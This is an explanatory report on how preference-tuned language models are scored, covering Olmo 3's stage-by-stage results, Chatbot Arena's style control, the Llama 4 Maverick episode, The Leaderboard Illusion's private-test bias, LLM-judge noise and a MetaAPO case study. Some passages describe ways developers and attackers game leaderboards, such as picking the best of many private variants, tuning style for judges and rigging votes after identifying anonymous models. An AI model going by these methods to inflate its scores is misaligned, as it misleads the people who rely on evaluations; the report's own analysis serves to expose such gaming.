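Poor labeling is another problem. An independent reward model scored the rejected answer higher in roughly 20% to 30% of the pairs in TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a fourth general dataset. Djuhera and colleagues selected the better examples from all five sources, and the resulting mixture gave better results than TuluDPO despite being 30% smaller. All 14 tests have right answers, so these results can't show whether a judge's scores would also have risen.

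*Olmo 3* (2025) reports both kinds of score after each stage of tuning: supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which programs check most of the answers. "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models reply directly. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Each cell gives the scores after the supervised, DPO and final stages, in that order.

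| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AIME 2025 | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |

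DPO raised both the judged score and the mathematics score of all four models. For the Think models, the developers took the chosen answers from a 32B Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6B Qwen model, so that the two would differ in reasoning quality. Training an early 7B version to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Here preference tuning added skills that further supervised tuning on the chosen answers did not, which limits how far the SOS-Bench results generalise.

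In the final stage, math scores rose for every model, while AlpacaEval scores fell for three of the four. The 7B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell only slightly, but the 32B Instruct model's fell ten points. A team choosing by AlpacaEval alone would have released the DPO version of the 32B model, which scored 23.3 on AIME, compared with 57.9 for the final version. The developers released the final version, which fits Lambert's account of how they weighed skills against judged chat performance.

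They also trained the 32B Think model for about three times as many steps. Its AIME score rose to 78.1 and its safety score to 83.6, while its AlpacaEval score fell back to 69.1, the same as before DPO. Measured by AlpacaEval alone, DPO and reinforcement learning together produced no net gain.

Training on tasks with checkable answers can also raise one benchmark score while another falls. *Olmo 3* reports that when reinforcement learning used only instruction-following checks, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in mathematics, code and general chat, with an LLM judge scoring the chat answers, kept both scores high. The paper credits the judge with keeping the chat answers well formed.

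### The value of a better manner

The 32B Instruct model's ten-point drop on AlpacaEval may partly reflect the loss of something users value. *Olmo 3* notes that people mostly use language models for advice and information, which often need little extended reasoning. Competition mathematics problems don't test whether a model can explain a medical letter clearly or adjust its tone to a worried reader.

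Lambert objects to calling RLHF "just style transfer" because he thinks a model that is more enjoyable to use is already worth something, whatever its benchmark scores, just as retelling familiar material well can produce a bestselling book. He attributes Llama 3's high Arena ratings to its livelier, more succinct style. If he is right, a better style doesn't require the long, heavily formatted answers that preference tuning often produces.

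## Can Chatbot Arena be gamed too?

So far, this report has used Chatbot Arena votes as the standard for LLM judges. But voters like style too, and many developers have reason to aim for a high place on the leaderboard because it brings them a lot of attention. The site's operator began as part of LMSYS, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and changed its name to Arena in 2026.

### Taking style out of the votes

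In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small models, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best. Many users found this hard to square with their own experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to find out how much presentation contributed to each rating. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

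β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, which the site converts into ratings. The z terms compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. A single regression estimates every β and γ from all the votes. If a model wins mostly when its answer is the longer one, the length term explains many of its wins and its β comes out lower.

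Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values on a style feature, such as length, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, style control uses one set of coefficients for all models, so distorting them with a single odd model should be much harder for a developer.

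Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, the usual scale for comparing such coefficients, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 rating points. An answer one unit ahead on all four features wins 58% of the time, an advantage of 56 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

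The table shows how some of the leading models ranked before and after the adjustment. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
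| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first three models in the table are small members of their families, and all three fell. This fits the idea that developers can teach a small model a popular style more easily than make it more capable. The changes were similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

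Style control, like AlpacaEval's length correction, can remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Votes from ordinary use can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials that would.

Style control also doesn't adjust for features left out of its regression. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and they extended style control to cover emojis and tone.

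### Llama 4 Maverick

Emojis played a part in the site's best-known controversy. In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version held second place on Chatbot Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* at first attributed the ranking to the released model, then added a correction.

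LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its rules as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). The technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported that the contests showed the variant consistently writing longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emojis. LMArena also had users vote on the released model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder.

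Thirty places is a large gap between two models with the same name, but style may not explain all of it, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The gap in rating may also have been smaller than the gap in rank suggests. The Decoder noted that scores on the leaderboard were often only slightly apart. It also noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Voters preferred the variant's answers, so in one sense its rating was accurate. The rating misled people because they assumed it belonged to the model they could download. The case also shows that a developer who tunes for human votes can rise far up the leaderboard with answers that share the features LLM judges reward.

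### Many private tests, one public score

Soon afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of 2 million contests and 243 models. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Its main criticism concerns tests of unreleased models. These were common. Arena counted more than 300 of them by spring 2025, alongside more than 400 public models. The researchers collected about 5,800 random contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, another 16 on the image leaderboard, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Developers saw the private results and could release one variant without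 publishing the others' scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouritism. It states that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

The paper also called the policy unstated, and LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena is partly right, since its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does describe anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in the same reply LMArena promised that future rules would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

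### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model. Each copy gets different prompts, opponents and voters, so the copies' ratings scatter around the true value. The highest rating is usually too high because it belongs to the luckiest copy. If each rating has a standard error of s points, the highest of the M ratings will on average be c × s points too high. The factor c depends only on M and is about 0.6 for two copies, 1.5 for ten, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50.

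With n votes against opponents of equal strength and known rating, and no ties, the standard error is about 347/√n points. For 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, so the best of 50 copies would be rated about 14 points too high. Ties make the results less variable, so if a third of the votes were ties, the excess would be about 12 points.

LMArena's own estimate is similar. Its simulation, which started from real votes, gave an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, adds that the excess shrinks towards zero as the published model collects new votes.

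*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much larger gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, and one of its summaries still gives 100 points for only ten. LMArena objects that the researchers drew the ratings from a bell curve and chose its width themselves. The width does determine the gain, and getting 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, four or five times what chance alone would produce with 3,000 votes.

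Real variants aren't identical, however. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true ratings. Choosing the best of M then gains

c × √(τ² + s²)

points over the average variant, and a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of the gain survives further voting. With 20 variants, τ = 20 and s = 6, the gain is 39 points, and about 36 of them are permanent.

LMArena's 11 points therefore measure only luck, while the 50 points also include true differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7* treats those differences as harmless, arguing that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Decoder reports that LMArena's team made a similar defence, calling it a good thing if private tests help developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

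This is a reasonable defence if voters prefer the most useful variant. But variants of one model tend to have similar knowledge and skills, so style could easily decide which one wins. Choosing the winner is then best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of answers and voters in place of a reward model. New votes on the winner correct for luck, but any advantage from its style remains.

The researchers tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The difference is ordinary noise, but a developer free to choose would still publish the 1069. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about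 twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

### Votes and prompts as training data

Each contest also gives the developer a prompt from a real user. Developers that run their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. When another company hosts a model, the developer often has only the public data, or can request 20% of the data from the model's contests.

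*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily share for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Private tests add to the imbalance. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

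LMArena replied that the share for open models was 40.9%, because the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data.

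To estimate how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps, the researchers trained a 7B Cohere model three times on different mixtures of examples. Some of the examples came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from Cohere's own data for instruction following, mathematics, coding and other languages. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
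|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while knowledge as measured by MMLU fell slightly. The gain with the judge is equivalent to 204 points on the rating scale.

LMArena has a strong objection: Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena. The experiment also didn't test chat data from another source, and any large set of good chat answers might have helped nearly as much. It shows that training on data from the site raises a model's scores from an LLM judge on similar prompts, but not how much voters would notice.

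Knowing last month's prompts could still help a developer prepare for next month's. In a sample of about 197,000 single-turn conversations, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies. Chatbot Arena's prompts are therefore less fresh than they seem, though far fresher than a fixed set. The site now limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

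A cheat could also manipulate the votes instead of training a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not test this, but it cites research in which attackers used few resources to identify the anonymous models, then voted for their favourite. Arena now discards conversations in which a visitor tries to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

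### How the site works now

Chatbot Arena is now a large business. LMArena raised $100 million in 2025 and promised that commercial goals would never compromise public trust or good science. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers, and LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June.

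The company that runs Chatbot Arena earns money from developers whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that any rating is wrong. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet some of the demands in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but not the main ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* called for Arena to publish the score of every tested variant and to set a strict limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. Developers may still test as many variants anonymously as the site has capacity for, receive the results in private and withdraw a model. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that a codenamed model's score becomes public only if the developer decides to release the model and it meets the site's rules. But once the test of a public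 model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had planned to do this only for models from developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted covers all models with pre-release votes but doesn't specify how many new votes are required. A model can also enter the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes. With so few, the 11-point excess from 50 identical tests would be about 19 points, because the standard error is √3 times as large.

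Other changes address the Maverick case. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers who offer a model on the site before its release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until voters have tested the public version.

The site has also changed how it chooses which models to show and how it retires them. Under its September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), models with higher ratings appeared in more contests. Now public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had found 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because the prompts change over time, and a retired model's old votes don't show how it would do on new ones.

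Style control is now the default on the main text leaderboard. The search leaderboard has used ordinary ratings by default since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently. Arena has published the history of four leaderboards with and without style control.

In 2026 Arena found two more biases in its votes. In March it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May Arena added a term for each bias to its regression. LLM judges have similar biases, but people may have the second for a different reason, since they could prefer a conversation to continue in the same manner.

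For AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, Arena no longer relies on preference votes alone. Its agent leaderboard, opened in June 2026, uses signals such as file downloads, repeated attempts and users' corrections. In October, Arena began using an LLM judge to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault.

### What a gap between judge and voters means

Gaming the votes takes more effort than gaming an LLM judge. Fifty private tests with 3,000 votes each require 150,000 human votes, which would cost $45,000 at the rate AlpacaEval's makers paid crowd workers. Fifty runs of AlpacaEval 2 cost less than $500. But visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for free, so a company with access to private tests doesn't pay the $45,000.

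The measured effects are also smaller with voters. One added sentence asking for more or less detail moved GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval score by the equivalent of 313 rating points. On Chatbot Arena, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points, and luck in 50 private tests adds about 11. The comparison is rough because these effects were measured in different ways. The Maverick variant shows that a determined developer can probably raise an Arena rating by more than these small amounts. Still, voters would not reward a model that sent the same irrelevant reply to everyone.

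Voters and LLM judges reward many of the same features, so a model can rise on both measures without becoming more useful. When only the judged score rises, voters may have been right to ignore a change that only suited the judge, or they may have missed a real improvement. For example, if tuning removes factual errors that few voters would check, a judge that detects the errors would raise the model's win rate, while its Arena rating would barely move. Tuning that only adds formatting the judge rewards could produce the same two scores. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as expert fact-checking or tests with right answers.

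## How should a score in an RLHF paper be read?

Papers on preference tuning still report AlpacaEval 2 scores, but those scores may come from quite different tests. The official setup uses 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Two papers also use 805 prompts but change both the judge and the baseline. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a recent version of GPT-4o as the judge and the May 2024 release of GPT-4o as the baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and compares each tuned model with its own untuned version.

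### One benchmark name, several tests

Haldar and colleagues train on rankings of five answers instead of pairs. With the best version of their method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters won 94.8% of its comparisons, and one with 8 billion won 55.3%. Each model was compared only with its own starting point, so the scores show that tuning changed the 3B model much more (by 506 rating points, against 37 for the 8B model). They don't show which tuned model gives better answers, because that also depends on how far apart the two were before tuning, which this test doesn't measure.

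The starting models were also easy to beat because they were base models, which lack the usual training to answer questions. When asked whether JavaScript is a back-end or front-end language, the untuned 1.5B Qwen model replied with one short sentence calling it front-end. Yang and colleagues tuned a model that also descends from Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 47.5% against GPT-4o. This doesn't make it worse than the model that scored 55.3%, because GPT-4o is a far stronger opponent than an untuned 8B model.

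Comparing a tuned model with its own starting point is still a sensible way to measure what tuning added. It also allows a fair comparison of methods within one paper, but not between papers. On the 3B Llama model, for instance, two older ranking methods scored 83.2% and 68.9% against the same opponent.

Adding the rating gap between two baselines converts a score from one to the other only if the same judge produced both the score and the gap, because the gap can differ between judges. GPT-4-0613 is 291 points behind GPT-4 Turbo according to the GPT-4 Turbo judge's verdicts, but 64 points behind according to Chatbot Arena votes.

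Some of the variation in judges is now unavoidable. OpenAI shut down the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's usual judge, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. A retired model can still serve as a baseline, because its answers to a fixed set of prompts are already saved, but it can't grade a new model. OpenAI says it will also shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, about three months after Haldar and colleagues' paper appeared. If a new paper copies rival models' scores from older papers and uses a newer judge for its own model, the scores come from two different tests.

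### How large a difference has to be

Even with one judge and one baseline, a win rate depends on which prompts happen to be in the benchmark. If the true win rate is p and there are n prompts, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a win rate p is largest when p is one half. With 805 prompts, it is then √(0.25/805) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. AlpacaEval 2 counts a narrow preference as a fraction of a win, which can only make the error smaller. For a plain win rate, the standard error is at most 2.2 points on 500 prompts, the size of Arena-Hard's original set, and about 7 points in a human study with 50 prompts.

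Papers usually compare two models on the same prompts, and then the error depends on how often their results differ. If one model wins and the other loses on a share s of the prompts, and the difference between their win rates is D, the standard error of that difference is

√((s − D²) / n).

Suppose two models differ on 30% of the 805 prompts and one leads by three points. The standard error is 1.9 points, and equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in eight. If they differ on only 10% of the prompts, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the same lead is fairly convincing. A reader can't work out the standard error from two win rates, so the paper has to report it.

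These formulas account only for variation in which prompts were chosen. Training the model again with a different random seed would also change its score. Haldar and colleagues ran five seeds and give standard errors for how well their models rank answers, but not in their table of AlpacaEval win rates. A larger benchmark, even one with 80,000 prompts, also won't remove a bias such as a judge's preference for lists.

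### Running the same judge twice

The judge also adds some noise. When Yorke reran Arena-Hard's GPT-4.1 judge on unchanged answers, the total score moved by only about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The judge ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model choose the most likely next word every time.

Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of the tested model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 49 in favour of the baseline. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43% of the prompts that had ended in a tie in a separate run, but for only about 5% of those that had a clear winner.

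GPT-4.1 mini ranked 7th in the second of the three runs and 11th in the other two, because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of one another. A paper that used only the second run could have reported a rise of four places that came entirely from the judge.

Yorke also changed the judge's instructions, and in an earlier experiment replaced the judge itself.

| What changed | Movement of the score, in points | Prompts with a different outcome |
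|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | Down 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | Down 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Down 4.0 | 35.0% |

Changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to Claude lowered the tested model's score by four points, even though the answers were the same. Many papers claim leads smaller than that. The models' ranking would stay the same if the new judge lowered every score equally, but Yorke tested only one pair of models, which isn't enough to show whether it does. Gemini gave almost the same score as GPT-4.1 but disagreed with it on more than a third of the prompts, so two judges can reach similar totals while preferring different answers.

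The judge was much more consistent when asked for a verdict without reasoning. Its outcome changed on only 5.6% of prompts when rerun, partly because it declared far more ties (43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%). AlpacaEval 2's judge doesn't explain its verdicts either, so it may be more consistent than Arena-Hard's, but consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are correct.

The 21.2% is probably high for a typical comparison, because Yorke chose two models with a published result close to 50%, which produces many close calls, and because each outcome combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. "Pinned and Still Unstable" reran four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. But a tuned model and its close rivals are often almost evenly matched too, so the higher figure is still relevant to papers on preference tuning.

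### What to look for in the paper

The reader should first check which judge and baseline were used, including their release dates, since "GPT-4o" refers to several models. The judge's instructions matter too, as Yorke's four-point drop shows. If a table mixes new measurements with scores from elsewhere, the reader should check that both used the same setup. Without this information, even a large difference between two rows may have nothing to do with the tuning.

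A reader also needs to know who labelled the training data. If the same model family labels the data and judges the answers, preference leakage can raise the score without making the answers better. The connection is often indirect, as when a team labels its data with an open reward model that learned from GPT-4's ratings and then reports scores from a GPT-4 judge. Haldar and colleagues used Qwen and Llama models to write the training answers, a Llama-based reward model to rank them, and an OpenAI model to judge the result. This kept the roles further apart, but a reader would still want to know whose preferences the reward model had learned.

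A paper should report answer length alongside win rates, both before and after tuning. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports all of these, which makes its results much easier to interpret. Its table covers Zephyr from supervised tuning through two rounds of DPO, the first on other models' answers and the second on Zephyr's own.

| Zephyr-7B | Average characters per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
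|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 824 | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| After one round | 1,903 | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| After two rounds | 2,575 | 36.9% | 33.3% |

The answers became three times as long. The raw gain is equivalent to 448 rating points and the length-controlled gain to 301, so correcting for length removes about a third. Some of the 301 points may still come from lists, bold type or a confident tone, which AlpacaEval doesn't correct for.

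The same study found a different result for Llama 3 8B Instruct. One round of DPO on other models' answers shortened its answers from 1,924 to 1,605 characters. Its raw win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%. A paper that reported only one of these rates could have called the training a small failure or a small success, depending on which one. I would not trust either description unless the paper also reported the answer lengths.

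A reader should also ask how many versions the team tried and how it chose the one it reported. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, for the same reason the best score from many private tests on Chatbot Arena is too high. The team can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. This matters most when the team tuned its own method's settings on the benchmark itself but ran rival methods with the settings from their original papers.

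Tests with right answers can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in the judge's scores. SOS-Bench showed that a large gain on Arena-Hard can come with slightly lower scores for knowledge. The tests should match the paper's claim. A paper that claims better reasoning needs results in mathematics or coding, while one that claims only a more pleasant assistant mainly needs to show that nothing important got worse. An average over many tests isn't enough, because it can hide a large drop in one.

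Finally, a score is easier to check if the model's weights are released, because another team can then test the model with a different judge or new prompts, and Chatbot Arena can collect votes on it. A benchmark's correlation with Arena ratings doesn't replace those votes. AlpacaEval's correlation has fallen on newer models, and even a high correlation is weak evidence about a single tuned model.

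A paper's own human comparison is a reasonable second best if the raters don't know which model wrote which answer. Getting the standard error down to two points takes about 625 prompts with one judgment each. At the $300 per 1,000 judgments that AlpacaEval's makers paid crowd workers, that costs less than $200. Crowd workers will miss some factual errors, but their judgments would reveal a ten-point loss with people where the LLM judge showed a two-point gain.

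### An example: MetaAPO

Yang and colleagues' paper gives enough detail to answer most of these questions. Their method, MetaAPO, combines the existing preference pairs that ordinary DPO uses with new answers that the model writes during training, as in online methods. New answers suit the model better but take time to produce.

MetaAPO uses a very small neural network to decide which existing pairs need new answers. The network looks at how well the model in training already separates the chosen answer from the rejected one, and gives the pair a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the model writes eight new answers to that prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The model then trains on both pairs with

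loss = w × (loss on the existing pair) + (1 − w) × (loss on the new pair).

The small network is also updated every few steps to give more weight to whichever kind of pair the model currently fits better.

The table shows some of the results for the Llama model. The Arena-Hard scores are those with style control.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
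|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 10.0% | 17.3% | 21.6% | 6.63 |
| DPO | 18.2% | 25.2% | 30.9% | 6.94 |
| Online DPO | 43.8% | 40.0% | 32.1% | 7.33 |
| PPO | 45.3% | 40.5% | 35.3% | 7.35 |
| MetaAPO | 47.5% | 43.2% | 40.8% | 7.56 |

Yang and colleagues trained all these models on UltraFeedback from the same supervised model, used the same reward model for the methods that needed one, and graded every model with the same judge. Comparing rows is therefore much more informative than reading any single score. MetaAPO's lead over plain DPO, 18 points with length control and 10 on Arena-Hard, is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

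Online DPO's advantage over plain DPO is less certain. It is 15 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but only about one point on Arena-Hard. A paper that reported only AlpacaEval scores would have made the improvement look much bigger.

MetaAPO's length-controlled lead over PPO is 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. MetaAPO also comes first in nine of the paper's ten columns for Llama and Qwen models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. (The exception is MT-Bench on Qwen, where plain DPO scored 7.83 and MetaAPO 7.78.) But the columns are not independent experiments, because five of them grade the same trained model. When Yang and colleagues switched to another reward model, PPO's length-controlled score rose from 40.5% to 49.0%, a gain about three times the size of MetaAPO's original lead, and that lead shrank to 1.4 points.

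The conditions may not have been quite equal either. MetaAPO started from a model that had already been through some DPO. Online DPO apparently didn't, because its published total time is exactly the sum of its sampling and training time, while MetaAPO's total includes another 21 minutes. A cleaner test kept MetaAPO's procedure and replaced only the small network with a fixed formula. The length-controlled score fell by 2.7 points and the Arena-Hard score by 7.7. The Arena-Hard drop is fairly good evidence that learning the weights helps, at least with this judge.

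GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4o judged the models, so the labels and the judgments come from the same family of models. Yang and colleagues trained their own reward models on UltraFeedback to avoid preference leakage. This kept the online methods from getting outside information that plain DPO didn't have, but the labels and the judge are still related. Since every method learned from these labels, the problem affects the size of all the gains more than the ranking of the methods.

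The main results don't include answer lengths, but the two AlpacaEval columns give some indication of them. The supervised model scores higher with length control than without it, while MetaAPO scores lower with it, so the supervised model's answers are probably shorter than GPT-4o's and MetaAPO's are probably longer. MetaAPO's gain over the supervised model is equivalent to 364 rating points without length control and 225 with it.

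Yang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to study how often to update MetaAPO's small network, while three rival methods ran with settings recommended in their own papers. This gives MetaAPO an advantage, though probably a small one, because its score levelled off once the updates were eight or more steps apart.

MetaAPO mostly did well on tests with right answers. Compared with the supervised model, it improved from 72.7% to 77.2% on GSM8K's school mathematics and stayed level on MMLU. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it fell from 71.0% to 68.2%, while online DPO fell to 63.4%. Keeping most of the ability to follow instructions is arguably a better reason to use MetaAPO than its small lead on AlpacaEval. Neither the IFEval result nor the time saved depends on GPT-4o's judgments. MetaAPO took 186 minutes in all, compared with 395 for online DPO and 936 for PPO.

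The main text names GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline for the Arena-Hard scores, but the appendix names GPT-4-0314, an older release. Rows in the table are still comparable if they all used the same baseline, but the scores shouldn't be compared with another paper's until the authors clarify which baseline they used.

Yang and colleagues published their code and also ran a human evaluation. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote which answer compared MetaAPO's answers to 50 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4o's. MetaAPO won 48% and lost 40%, which is a score of 54% if ties count as half a win, with a margin of about 13 points either way. SELM, another online method, scored 36%. The judge's scores for the two methods were only four points apart, so MetaAPO's lead may be larger with human annotators, though with 50 prompts chance could just about produce an 18-point gap.

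The sample can't show that an 8B model is as good as GPT-4o, even on prompts like these, and AlpacaEval includes few of the hard coding and mathematics questions where a small model would fall behind. The human study does offer some sign that MetaAPO's advantage over SELM isn't just due to GPT-4o's preferences.
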